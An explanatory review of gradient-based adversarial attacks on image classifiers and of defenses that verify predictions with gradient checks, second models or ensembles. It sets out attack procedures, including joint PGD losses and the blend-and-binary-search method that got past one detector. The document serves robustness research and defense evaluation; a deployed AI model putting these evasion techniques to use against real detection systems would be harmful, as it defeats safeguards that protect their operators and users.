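# Multi-Step Verification and Model Ensembles as Defenses against Gradient-Based Attacks

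## What is a gradient-based attack, and what does it mean to verify a prediction?

A gradient-based attack deliberately causes a machine-learning model to make a mistake. The attacker starts with an ordinary input, such as a photograph of a cat that an image classifier labels correctly, and uses the model's gradients to work out which small changes to the pixels will change the label. The altered picture usually looks the same to a person. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example. People fooled linear spam filters this way as early as 2004, according to NIST (2025), the US standards agency, and in 2013 two research groups independently found that gradients can be used to create adversarial examples for neural networks too.

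One defense is to make the model harder to fool. In adversarial training, the best-known method, developers attack the model while they train it and teach it the correct labels for the attacked inputs. Another defense is to leave the model unchanged and verify its predictions. The system accepts the model's label only if a further computation supports it, and otherwise rejects the input or hands it to a person. That computation may be a gradient search run by the defender, a second model, or a group of models. The attacker must then fool the check as well as the model, but how much harder that is remains an open question.

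The vocabulary for attacks on machine learning is fairly settled. In the terms of the 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy, a gradient-based attack is an *evasion attack*, which means it happens after training and the attacker controls the input, but leaves the model's weights alone, to get a wrong output. NIST (2026) released a new draft of the taxonomy on 9 November 2026, with comments open until 18 December. The draft sorts attacks by the stage of a system's life at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. It concentrates on agents, meaning systems that act as well as answer, but the same categories fit an attack on a plain classifier.

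### Following the gradient

A model's loss measures how badly its output fits a given label. During training, developers compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and adjust the weights to lower the loss. In a gradient-based attack, the attacker holds the weights fixed, computes the gradient of the same loss with respect to the *input*, and adjusts the input to raise the loss.

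For example, a toy classifier might take two inputs, a and b, compute the score 2a − b, and answer "yes" when the score is positive. At a = 0.3 and b = 0.5, the score is 0.1, so the answer is "yes". The gradient of the score is (2, −1), so the score rises with a and falls with b. An attacker who can change each input by at most 0.1 therefore lowers a to 0.2 and raises b to 0.6. The score becomes 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, and the answer changes to "no".

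Neither change was large, but both moved the score in the same direction, so their effects added up to 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3. Images have far more inputs. A picture in CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small color photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three color values each, or 3,072 numbers in all. If a linear score had a weight of only 0.01 on each number, changing every number by 8/255 could still shift the score by about 0.96.

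That 8/255 is a *perturbation budget*, the largest change the attacker may make. Color values run from 0 to 255, so each value can change by up to eight levels. This is an L∞ budget, which caps the largest single change. An L2 budget instead caps the Euclidean length of the whole change, so a few pixels can change a lot if the rest barely change. Attackers outside the laboratory need not stay within either budget. NIST describes a commercial phishing-page detector that is itself an ensemble of several models. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked and blurred images, without using optimization.

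For the toy classifier one step is enough, since its gradient is the same everywhere. One can even prove that no change below 1/30 per input will flip the answer, because 3 × 1/30 is exactly the score of 0.1 that the attacker has to overcome. A proof of this sort, that no input within the budget changes the output, is a *certificate*. In a deep network the gradient shifts as the input moves, so that one-line proof no longer works and a single step often misses. The attacker takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each. This is *projected gradient descent*, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard attack. For an L∞ budget the update is

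x₍ₜ₊₁₎ = Proj[ x₍ₜ₎ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(x₍ₜ₎, y)) ]

Here x₍ₜ₎ is the input after t steps, y the true label, L the loss, ∇ₓ L its gradient with respect to the input, and α the step size. The sign function keeps only the gradient's direction, up or down, for each pixel value. Proj, the projection, moves any value outside the budget to the nearest permitted one. Suppose a color value starts at 100, the budget is eight levels, and the step size is two. After four upward steps the value is 108. A fifth would take it to 110, and the projection would return it to 108. Attackers commonly start from a random point inside the budget and often repeat the attack from several such points.

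In this form the attack is *untargeted*, because any wrong label counts as success. In a *targeted* attack, the attacker picks a particular wrong label and changes the input to lower the loss for that label.

An experiment by Mądry and colleagues supports using PGD to represent gradient attackers in general. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images and found that the final loss values were close together, with no outliers. They conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not find much better solutions than PGD does. This is unproven, and isolated inputs with a far higher loss may exist where gradient search rarely lands. A badly tuned PGD can also miss even common high-loss inputs.

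### What the attacker knows

In a *black-box attack*, the attacker can send inputs and see outputs but knows little or nothing else. An attacker who sees confidence scores can still estimate gradients from how the scores change, and NIST reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The attacker can also train a substitute model, attack it, and try the result on the real target. Researchers call it *transfer* when this works. In a *white-box attack*, the attacker knows the architecture and weights and can compute exact gradients. Many real cases fall between the two, and NIST calls these gray-box attacks.

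An *adaptive attack* is designed with knowledge of the defense, including its decision rule and threshold. NIST's definition of white-box attacks includes adaptive attacks, but it helps to separate the two when a system checks its predictions, because an attacker may have every weight of a classifier without knowing that a second model checks its output.

Much of the trouble in this field comes from tests that made precisely that assumption. Suppose a defender runs PGD against the classifier alone and then shows the results to the second model. The second model may well reject most of them, since nothing in the attack pushed the inputs toward fooling it. The defender has then measured the check against an attacker who has never heard of it. An informed attacker writes both models into a single loss, for instance

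L₍joint₎(x) = L₍main₎(x, t) + λ · L₍check₎(x, t)

where t is the wrong label the attacker wants, L₍main₎ is the main model's loss for that label, L₍check₎ measures how far the check is from accepting it, and λ sets the balance between the two. PGD then steps downhill on the sum. This is a *joint attack*: one input, optimized to fool the main model and every check at once.

An attack weakens a check much more when the attacker can use the check's gradient. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), which covers models that take both images and text, an independent verifier's discrimination score fell from 0.655 on clean inputs to 0.480 when the attacker saw only the verifier's scores, and to 0.287 when the attacker had access to its gradient (a white-box attack).

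In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen of the published defenses they studied. Nearly all the original papers had included an adaptive test, but often they reused an attack that had broken an earlier defense without rethinking it for the new one. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new technology, and their attacks were simpler than the ones they replaced, staying as close as possible to plain gradient descent on a well-chosen loss. They concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defense needs its own attack.

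A defender also has more to prove than an attacker. As *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) pointed out, an attacker has to find only one attack that works, while a defender has to show that none exists.

### AutoAttack and masked gradients

AutoAttack is the standard test battery for the part of robustness testing that researchers can automate. It combines four attacks and requires no tuning. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced it in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, where they traced many failures of PGD to its fixed step size and its usual loss function, cross-entropy.

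Two of AutoAttack's four attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically. They begin with steps twice as large as the budget, halve them whenever progress stalls, and resume from the best point so far. One keeps the cross-entropy loss, while the other is targeted and uses a difference between class scores divided by another such difference, so multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't change the loss. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and searches at random with up to 5,000 queries. AutoAttack counts an input as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds.

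Croce and Hein ran the AutoAttack battery on 49 published models without random components. All but one of the models were less robust than originally reported, 13 of them by more than ten percentage points and eight by more than thirty. They proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test and did not claim that it is the strongest possible attack. It needs an addition to test systems that check their predictions, because the standard version attacks a classifier and ignores any separate rule for rejecting inputs.

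Researchers are still improving the components. In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (April 2026), Al-Najjar and Jelasity tested a network that classifies 92.44% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 70.28% under the untargeted cross-entropy attack and to 67.29% under the targeted attack, which took about seven times as long. Any accuracy measured under attack is an upper limit on the network's robustness, because a better attack could lower it.

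Sometimes the gap is very large, usually because of *gradient masking*, in which the attack gets useless gradients and the model looks robust even though the harmful inputs still exist. Athalye and colleagues described three causes. A defense may contain operations that have no usable derivative, it may add randomness that makes each gradient a noisy sample, or it may chain so many computations that the gradient vanishes or explodes. Of nine defenses at a leading 2018 conference that claimed white-box robustness without a proof, seven relied on such effects, and the team broke six of those completely and one partially. Masking can also arise by accident. One network in Croce and Hein's survey was correct on 79.67% of inputs under the cross-entropy version of PGD, but on only 40.22% under the full battery of attacks. Its class scores were so large that the computer rounded nearly every entry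 of the gradient to zero, and dividing the scores by a constant restored a gradient PGD could use. Checks built from several models can also cause masking, so a tester has to rule it out before concluding that a check makes a model more robust.

### Three ways to check a label

In a *PGD agreement check*, the defender changes the input with gradient steps and accepts the label only if the predictions respond or agree as expected. A *pair verifier* is a second model, and the system accepts the first model's prediction only if the second gives it enough support. An *ensemble verifier* consists of several models, and the system accepts or rejects the prediction based on their vote, their average output or whether they all agree.

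The word "verify" overstates what these checks do. An accepted input has passed a test, but an attacker may have built it to pass. Only a certificate rules that out, and most of these checks don't provide one.

Many checks produce a score and compare it with a threshold. To *calibrate* a check, the defender runs it on held-out ordinary inputs and sets the threshold so that the check rejects a chosen share of them, often 5%.

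### Counting successes

Published results use several different rates, and they are easy to confuse because they count over different groups of inputs.

| Measure | Counted over | Share that it reports |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | all attempted attacks | attempts that reach the attacker's goal against the whole system |
| Bypass rate | inputs that already fool the main model | inputs that the check also accepts |
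| Residual success rate | all attempted attacks | attempts that still succeed with the defense in place and its threshold set |
| Robust accuracy | all test inputs, under attack | inputs that the system still classifies correctly |
| False-positive rate | ordinary inputs | inputs that the check wrongly rejects |

Papers on detectors often report the success rate against the main model and the bypass rate separately, so the reader has to combine them. *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026), which trains a pair verifier to resist joint attacks, reports success rates of 96.4% to nearly 100% against the classifier across its experiments, and a bypass rate of about 57% on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. If we use 98% as a round figure for the success rate against the classifier, about 980 of 1,000 attempts fool it. The verifier accepts 57% of those, or about 559, so the residual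 success rate is 0.98 × 0.57, or about 56%.

Multiplying the two rates is valid only if both come from the same attack on the same inputs. An attacker who puts more weight on fooling the check may fool the classifier less often, so multiplying a high success rate from one experiment by a low bypass rate from another does not give the result of either attack.

Most of the remaining 44% consists of rejected inputs, for which the attacker got no wrong label accepted but the user got no answer, so it isn't a robust accuracy either. The conversion is simpler for a classifier without a check. Croce and Hein measured a CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's group at 87.14% accuracy on clean images and 44.04% under AutoAttack, so the attacks succeeded on roughly half of the images that the network otherwise gets right.

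The false-positive rate needs to be reported with all of these, because a check that rejects everything has a bypass rate of zero. Vashagh and Razavi-Far aimed for 5% and measured 5.55% on clean CIFAR-10 images. At that rate, a service that handles a million ordinary inputs a day would wrongly reject about 55,500 of them.

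## Can a defender expose an attack by running PGD on the incoming input?

The simplest PGD agreement check needs only one model. The defender runs a gradient attack on every incoming input and rejects those that respond to it differently from ordinary inputs.

Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019) built such a check in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*. It relies on the fact that random noise rarely changes an ordinary image's label, yet a gradient search can change it within a few small steps.

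Both can be true because an image has so many pixel values. Suppose again that a linear score has a weight of 0.01 on each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture, this time with color values from 0 to 1. Random noise of about 0.01 per number mostly cancels out, and the score typically moves by about 0.0055. A gradient step of 0.01 per number pushes every number in the harmful direction, so nothing cancels and the score moves by about 0.31, 55 times as far. If the score started at 0.1, noise would almost never change the label, but a single gradient step would.

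Yu and colleagues expected that an attacker could not make an image that both resists random noise and changes class within the usual number of gradient steps. Random noise can push the image back out if the attack stops just inside the wrong class. Moving the image deeper protects it from noise, but the defender then needs unusually many gradient steps to move it out.

### Three tests and what they caught

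The detector computes three numbers for each input x:

- Δ measures how much the prediction changes under noise. The defender adds Gaussian noise ε and sums the changes in all the class probabilities: Δ = ‖h(x) − h(x + ε)‖₁, where h(x) is the list of probabilities. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and 0.01 on CIFAR-10.
- Kₜ is the number of PGD steps it takes to reach a chosen other class. On ImageNet the defender allows up to 200 steps and a total change of 0.03 per color value.
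- Kᵤ is the number of PGD steps it takes to reach any other class at all, with up to 1,000 steps allowed.

The detector rejects an input if any of the three values exceeds its threshold. Yu and colleagues set the thresholds so that the detector rejected either 10% or 20% of ordinary images.

They did test an attacker who knew about the detector and minimized a loss with four parts: one to get the wrong label, one to keep the prediction stable under noise, and two to ensure that a single gradient step would nearly change the label again, as it would for an ordinary image. The attacker could change each color value by up to 0.1, about three times the usual 8/255, which often left visible distortion. The detection rates below are for the PGD version of this attack on ImageNet, when the detector rejects 20% of ordinary images.

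| Attacker's learning rate | Δ alone | Kₜ alone | Kᵤ alone | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 58.5% | 20.5% | 0.1% | 49.4% |
| 0.03 | 13.2% | 64.9% | 0.1% | 49.0% |
| 0.1 | 6.6% | 72.4% | 0.2% | 61.2% |

When the attacker took larger steps, the attacked images passed the noise test more often and the Kₜ test less often. Yu and colleagues took this as evidence that an attacker has to choose which test to fail. Kᵤ caught almost nothing here, but they kept it because it helped against untargeted attacks. The three tests share one allowance of false positives, so each needs a looser threshold, and the combined detection rate can be lower than a single test's.

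In the worst case on ImageNet, the detector caught 49% of attacks, or 26.4% when it rejected only 10% of ordinary images. On CIFAR-10 the corresponding figures were 37.4% and 18.7%. Feature Squeezing, an earlier detector that compares predictions before and after smoothing the image, caught almost none of the ImageNet attacks that took it into account. The new detector caught at least 97.6% of attacks while rejecting 5% of ordinary images when the attacker knew the classifier but not the detector and had the smaller budget of 0.03.

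Even at face value, these numbers are not very reassuring. Nearly every attack fooled the classifier, so detecting 49% of them still lets about 51% succeed, and the detector wrongly flags one ordinary image in five.

The detector is also slow. An ordinary ImageNet picture took about five seconds to check, 4.5 of them spent computing Kᵤ. Ordinary images can take many untargeted steps to change label, so the defender has to allow for many steps to avoid rejecting them. At that rate, checking a million images a day would take about 58 processors running continuously.

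After trying several variations of their attack, Yu and colleagues suggested that it "could be the optimal first-order attack algorithm" against their detector, but the attack was far from optimal. They did not claim that the detector was unbreakable.

### How a simpler attack got through

Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the four-part loss was the problem. Four terms are hard to lower at once, and the term for the wrong label could easily outweigh the others. They dropped the loss and attacked in two stages instead.

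The attackers first ran 100 steps of ordinary PGD to make an adversarial image that the classifier got wrong with high confidence. This image passes the noise test but fails the step-counting tests because it lies too far from the decision boundary. They then blended it with the original photograph. As the adversarial image's share of the blend grows, the label flips at some point. The attackers looked for a blend beyond that point that was stable enough to pass the noise test and still close enough to the boundary to pass the step-counting tests.

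Their first version tried 1,000 evenly spaced blends. It took several minutes per image, because each trial ran the detector's own PGD, and it sometimes missed solutions in which the adversarial image made up less than 0.01% of the blend. A binary search worked better. They moved a blend toward the original if it withstood noise but was too far from the boundary, and back toward the adversarial image if it was close to the boundary but too sensitive to noise. If it failed both tests, they made a new adversarial image and started again.

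This reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, with none of the attacked images detected. Tramèr and colleagues stayed within the original paper's budget. The attack therefore succeeded undetected on over 99% of ImageNet images, compared with about half implied by the first evaluation.

Tramèr and colleagues also found that the detector's version of PGD left out the sign function and used the raw gradient, which can be 100,000 times smaller when the classifier is confident than when two classes are nearly tied. The number of steps the detector counted therefore depended heavily on the classifier's confidence as well as on the distance to the boundary. They investigated because PGD in the original evaluation had succeeded 8.5% of the time with one common loss and over 32% with another, although success rates with the two usually differ by a few points at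 most. The detector's developers told them that leaving out the sign function was intentional. Tramèr and colleagues thought the detector would probably have worked better with it, but left open whether that would have made it more robust.

An attacked image could pass all the tests because the conflict that Yu and colleagues had seen between the two criteria came from the optimization. During their attack, the part of the loss for Kₜ had stayed high while the part for noise came down, and they concluded that the criteria were mutually exclusive. But every ordinary image that the detector accepts meets both, so the criteria cannot exclude each other in general.

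In the linear example, random noise of 0.01 per number rarely moves the score by more than 0.02, while the defender's gradient search, with a budget of 0.03 per number, can move it by about 0.9. If an image's score is between 0.02 and 0.9 away from the boundary, on either the right or the wrong side, the noise rarely changes its label but the search can. A deep network is not linear and might not have had such a zone, but the binary search found one for nearly every image.

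### Signatures that point in opposite directions

Researchers disagree about whether an attacked input's label should be easier or harder to change than a clean input's. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (Morimoto, Morita and Ono, 2026) describes several detectors that attack the incoming input again and reject it if its label changes too easily. One of these, Attack as Defense, counts iterations much as Yu's detector does, but treats a low count as a sign of an attacked input rather than of a clean one. The reasoning is that many attacks look for the smallest change that works, so they stop just past the boundary.

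Findings about noise conflict in a similar way. In *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025) found that small random noise changed the internal representation of an attacked image less than that of an ordinary image in CLIP, a model that matches images with written descriptions. They call this "false stability". Attacked images became disproportionately sensitive only with stronger noise.

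These findings may all be correct, since different attacks leave different traces. An attack that minimizes the change to the image leaves it near the decision boundary, while PGD with a fixed budget can push it much deeper into the wrong class. A defender who relies on one signature assumes a particular type of attack, and an attacker who knows the rule can use a different type.

The same thing happened to a related detector that measures how a classifier's raw class scores shift under noise. *Are Odds Really Odd?* (Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran, 2019) tested it on CIFAR-10 with a false-positive rate of 5%. At one noise setting, it caught 98.6% of standard attacks and 88.2% when the attacker included noisy copies of the image in the optimization. The detector caught no attacks when the attacker imitated the raw scores of ordinary images.

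### Repairing the input instead of rejecting it

Rejecting a suspicious input is not always enough. A self-driving car that discards its image of a tampered stop sign still fails to stop, and Morimoto and colleagues point out that braking whenever the detector raises an alarm is also dangerous. Several newer methods therefore use the defender's gradient steps to recover the correct label.

The method of Morimoto and colleagues runs after a detector and treats every input it receives as adversarial. It takes gradient steps that lower the classifier's confidence in the current label until the label changes, then returns the new label as the one the input had before the attack. It needs no training and no preset number of steps. In tests with up to seven kinds of attack on images and speech, it was more stable across attacks than an earlier repair method and simple transformations of the input.

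The repair works best when the attack made a minimal change, because the nearest boundary is then probably the one that the attacker crossed. Morimoto and colleagues acknowledge that it is harder to repair inputs from black-box attacks that end far from the boundary, and inputs from targeted attacks that aim at a class the model considered unlikely. An attacker who knew about the repair could move the input to a place where crossing the nearest boundary leads to another wrong class. If the detector wrongly flags an ordinary image, the repair also changes its label from right to wrong.

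Xing and colleagues' test-time counterattack uses false stability to decide when to intervene. The defender first adds random noise of up to 4/255 to the image and measures how far CLIP's representation moves, relative to the representation's length. If it moves by 20% or more, the defender treats the image as ordinary and passes it to the classifier with only the noise added. Otherwise, the defender takes PGD steps that push the representation as far as possible from where it started, and averages the resulting changes with more weight on the later steps. This doesn't require knowing the right label, because moving in any direction away from the attacked representation is enough.

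Against a 10-step PGD attack with a budget of 1/255, two counterattack steps raised CLIP's average accuracy on 16 datasets from 2.7% to 39.2%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 61.5% to 59.8%. Random noise alone raised accuracy under attack to only 3.9%, so most of the gain came from the gradient steps. With a budget of 4/255 and five counterattack steps, accuracy under attack rose from 0.1% to 20.6%, and clean accuracy fell to 56.0%. Clean accuracy fell much more on some datasets. On ImageNet, it fell from 59.7% to 49.4% with two steps and to 34.0% with five.

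In all these tests the attacker knew CLIP's weights but not that a counterattack would follow. Xing and colleagues describe how an attacker who expected the counterattack could approximate it with a single gradient step and include it in the attack's loss, but they report no results for this. The counterattack helped less when the model was already robust, adding only 2.5 and 2.1 percentage points on two versions of CLIP that had been through supervised adversarial training.

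AlignFix combines the gradient steps with a second model. Nirala, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *AlignFix*, start from the observation that normally trained and adversarially trained models rely on different features. Attacks built on one kind of model often fail on the other, and the two models agree more often if someone nudges the input toward the correct class. The procedure has three steps:

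1. The normally trained model predicts a class.
2. The defender moves the input toward that class, using a joint loss from both models.
3. If the two models now agree, or still agree, the system accepts the prediction. If they don't, it returns the adversarially trained model's original answer.

Nirala and colleagues tested AlignFix on CIFAR and ImageNet images with two families of networks. They describe it as highly effective against black-box attacks, including those that query the system for scores, see only its decisions, or transfer from another model. It makes sense that AlignFix would stop many transferred inputs, because an input built on one of the two models tends not to fool the other, and nudging it toward the right class can then restore agreement.

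Parts of AlignFix's design could help a white-box attacker. Normally trained models have almost no resistance to white-box attacks, so the attacker can largely choose the class that the first model predicts. The defender then moves the input toward that class on both models at once. The attacker only has to bring the input close enough to the wrong class on the adversarially trained model for the defender's change to move it the rest of the way. AlignFix could then be less robust than the adversarially trained model alone. Measuring how often this happens would require attacking the full procedure. AlignFix's claim to robustness covers only black-box attacks.

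### What happened when attackers included the defender's steps

Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, ran this kind of test on nine defenses that run an optimization for each input. All nine were less robust than their developers had reported, and four lost more than half of their reported robust accuracy. The table shows six of them, which all change the input with gradient steps before classifying it. The figures are robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, and the last column gives the computing time relative to the underlying classifier.

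| Defense | Reported | Re-tested | Classifier alone | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge Defense: raise the loss for all classes at once | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Anti-Adversary: raise confidence in the predicted class | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Make predictions consistent across altered copies | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Look clean to a discriminator, one step | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
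| Look clean to a discriminator, several steps | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Reverse the attack with a self-supervised loss | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |

Hedge Defense is the method most similar to the CLIP counterattack. It takes 20 PGD steps that raise the summed loss over all classes, on the theory that wrong predictions have steeper gradients and so change first. When Croce and colleagues attacked the classifier alone and fed the results to the defense, it seemed to raise accuracy from 63.0% to 65.9%. They then attacked the classifier and defense together. They ran the defense to get each prediction, computed the gradient as if the defense had left the input unchanged, and averaged over the defense's random starting points. Accuracy fell to 61.0%, below that of the undefended classifier. On two other classifiers, the apparent gains of six and nine points almost entirely disappeared.

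Anti-Adversary could not have helped much, because it takes two gradient steps that make the classifier more confident in whatever it already predicts. Apart from rounding errors, the prediction stays the same. Any measured gain must come from gradient masking: the classifier reports high confidence almost everywhere, so its scores no longer help attacks that rely on them. Croce and colleagues used a black-box attack that needs only the predicted labels, and accuracy under attack was 66.6% with and without the defense. AlignFix's resistance to score-based attacks could also come from unhelpful scores. However, AlignFix can change the predicted label, and it reportedly also resists attacks that use no scores.

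Some of the original evaluations were flawed because they tested the defense mostly on unaltered images. By default, AutoAttack returns the original image when its attack fails, as it often does against a robust classifier, and these evaluations passed that output to the defense. For one defense, which adds a layer meant to settle into a stable state, this procedure gave an accuracy of 60.9%. When Croce and colleagues passed on the altered images even where they had not fooled the robust classifier, accuracy was 52.2%, slightly below the 53.9% of the classifier alone.

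Five of the nine defenses used a classifier that was already robust, and none of those five improved on it. The clearest gain came from a defense that adds noise to the image and removes it with a generative model. It raised the accuracy under attack of a classifier with no robustness to 33.7%, compared with the 69.7% originally reported, and multiplied computing time by 176. The effect is real, but ordinary adversarial training does better with much less computation.

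Xing and colleagues later tried Hedge Defense and Anti-Adversary on CLIP, which has no robustness of its own. Under attack with a budget of 4/255, accuracy was 1.2% with Hedge Defense and 0.5% with Anti-Adversary, even though the attacker did not know about either defense. Xing and colleagues' own counterattack did far better in the same test. But given the record of similar methods, there is little reason to expect it to keep that lead against an attacker who includes the counterattack in the loss.

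Croce and colleagues still consider the approach promising, and they suggest that the defender's extra computation could become an advantage if it forced the attacker to compute even more. Yu's detector shows how hard that is. An attacker can narrow the blend down to 0.01% in about 14 halvings, which take little more than a minute at roughly five seconds per check. The attacker runs this search once for each attacked image, while the defender spends five seconds on every ordinary image that arrives.

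## How far does a second model that must agree reduce white-box attacks?

A defender who runs PGD on the classifier still depends on a model that the attacker has already fooled. With a pair verifier, the attacker has to find one input for which both models accept the same wrong label. The check takes little compute because it needs only one ordinary prediction from the second model and no gradient search.

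A pair also lets the defender keep an accurate classifier. Adversarial training usually makes a classifier less accurate on ordinary images. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) found that on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, adversarially trained classifiers were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on such images than normally trained ones with the same or a similar architecture. In a pair, the normally trained classifier can supply the labels while a less accurate but more robust model checks them.

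### Why the same top label is weak evidence

The simplest rule accepts a label if both models rank it first, but a label can rank first by a small margin. With ten classes, a probability of 11% is enough if the other nine classes get just under 10% each. An attacker can therefore stop as soon as the wrong label is narrowly ahead in the second model. If the defender instead requires the second model to give the first model's label a probability of at least, say, 60%, the attacker has to push the input further.

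With a probability, the defender can also calibrate a threshold, whereas under plain agreement the false-positive rate is fixed by how often the two models label ordinary inputs differently.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far use the probability and call it more informative than plain agreement, but they do not compare the two rules. A threshold that allows few false positives can be more lenient than plain agreement.

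### Training a verifier on attacks against both models

Vashagh and Razavi-Far start with a ResNet-18, a fairly small standard image network. They train it normally and then freeze it. The verifier begins as an exact copy, and from then on only the verifier's weights change. For each training image with true label y, they pick a wrong label r and run seven PGD steps, within a budget of 8/255, to lower

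L₍train₎(x) = CE₍classifier₎(x, r) − CE₍verifier₎(x, y) + 0.05 · G(x, r)

CE is the cross-entropy loss, which is low when a model gives the label a high probability. The PGD steps therefore push the classifier toward the wrong label and the verifier away from the right one. G makes the classifier's internal activations resemble those of genuine members of class r.

To compute G, Vashagh and Razavi-Far build an "activation signature" for each class. They select up to 256 activation values in the classifier's later layers that best distinguish genuine members of the class from attacked images that the classifier assigns to it, then record each value's median and spread among the genuine members. G is small when an image is about as close to the signature of class r, and about as far from the other signatures, as a genuine member of r would be.

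The verifier then trains on the clean and the attacked version of each image, with y as the correct label for both. Mistakes on the attacked version count 1.5 times as much. A distillation term in the loss keeps the verifier's probabilities on clean images close to the classifier's. Without the parts that involve the classifier, this would be ordinary adversarial training.

The signatures play no part once the system is running. The classifier picks a label ŷ, and the check computes

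A(x) = 1 − p₍verifier₎(ŷ | x)

If the classifier labels an image "dog" and the verifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.3, the score is 0.7. The system rejects the image if the score reaches the threshold for dogs. Each class has its own threshold because model confidence varies by class. To set the thresholds, Vashagh and Razavi-Far run the pair on held-out clean images, group the images by the classifier's label, and choose the score that 5% of each group exceeds. The system takes about 0.4 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image.

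### What got past the verifier

Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested the method on three image collections with ten classes each: CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house-number digits) and STL-10 (larger photographs, with far fewer labeled training examples). They repeated everything with three random seeds. The attacker ran 80 steps of joint PGD against the classifier and verifier, with a budget of 8/255, and aimed for an assigned wrong label. Each evaluation kept 1,000 attacked images, 100 per target label. The classifier had labeled all of them correctly before the attack and gave the attacker's label afterward.

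They also attacked four detectors that need no second model, including each detector's score in the attacker's loss. Two of the detectors use the classifier's outputs and two use its activations. The table shows the bypass rates.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained verifier | 57.2% | 56.9% | 51.3% |
| Highest class probability | 99.4% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| Energy, computed from all class scores | 99.3% | 97.0% | 99.9% |
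| Distance from typical activations | 100% | 97.0% | 99.7% |
| Logistic regression on activations | 98.0% | 98.6% | 100% |

The verifier stopped 43% to 49% of the attacked images, while the other detectors stopped almost none. Attacked images usually looked more normal to those detectors than clean images did. On CIFAR-10, a randomly chosen attacked image scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one only 1.9% of the time with the energy score, compared with 79.1% of the time with the verifier's score.

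Two other attacks with the same L∞ budget gave almost identical results. On CIFAR-10, 57.5% of images bypassed the defense with a version of PGD that adapts its step size, and 57.1% with an attack that starts from AutoAttack's outputs. Vashagh and Razavi-Far suggest that the verifier has learned properties that different attacks share. However, these attacks are closely related, and the one that starts from AutoAttack finishes with 80 steps of joint PGD. With an L2 budget, the bypass rate on CIFAR-10 was 95.6%.

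### Adversarial training does the work

Vashagh and Razavi-Far also removed parts of the method one at a time on CIFAR-10. In this test, the complete verifier had a bypass rate of 53.8%, slightly below its average over three seeds. Without training on attacked images, the rate rose to 99.8%. A second model that had seen only clean images added no useful protection, at least when it began as a copy of the first and distillation kept it similar. When two models are this similar, an attack that fools one will probably fool the other.

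The activation signatures, which gave the method its name, made detection worse. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained the verifier without them, the bypass rate fell from 57.2% to 51.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 56.4% to 53.2% in a matching comparison on SVHN. One possible reason is that an attack used in training is less optimized to fool the verifier when it must also match the target class's activations, so the verifier trains on easier examples. The signatures improved the verifier's accuracy on clean images, clearly on CIFAR-10 and slightly on SVHN. Distillation also improved clean accuracy but made little difference to detection.

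### Would one robust classifier do better?

If adversarial training supplies the protection, a defender could use a single adversarially trained classifier instead of the pair. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests such classifiers with AutoAttack. In April 2026, its best network on CIFAR-10 correctly classified 93.68% of clean images and 73.71% of images attacked with a budget of 8/255. The network is very large, and its developers trained it with 300 million extra synthetic images.

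A ResNet-18 on the leaderboard is a closer comparison because it has the same architecture as the verifier and almost the same accuracy on clean images (85.71%, against the verifier's 85.70%). Its accuracy under attack is 52.48%. According to Bunzel, the leaderboard's models all date from 2024 or earlier, so better ones may exist.

That 52.48% is not directly comparable to the 43% of attacks that the verifier stopped, because robust accuracy and bypass rate are calculated over different groups of images.

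The attackers also had different goals. RobustBench's attacker succeeds with any wrong label, while Vashagh and Razavi-Far's needs a particular one. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) note in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that untargeted attacks are in theory strictly easier. The difference can be large. In *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024), an adversarially trained ResNet-18 had 82.92% accuracy on clean inputs, 51.81% under untargeted 10-step PGD, and 73.02% when PGD aimed at a random wrong label.

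A more useful measure is how often an attacker gets a wrong label accepted on images that the system's classifier labels correctly before the attack. For the pair, this is the residual success rate of about 56%. For a single classifier, it is the drop in accuracy divided by the clean accuracy.

| System on CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Correct answers on clean images | Attack | Wrong label accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
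| Classifier and verifier | 88–93% | targeted, 80 steps | about 56% |
| Robust ResNet-18 on RobustBench | 85.7% | untargeted, AutoAttack | 39% |
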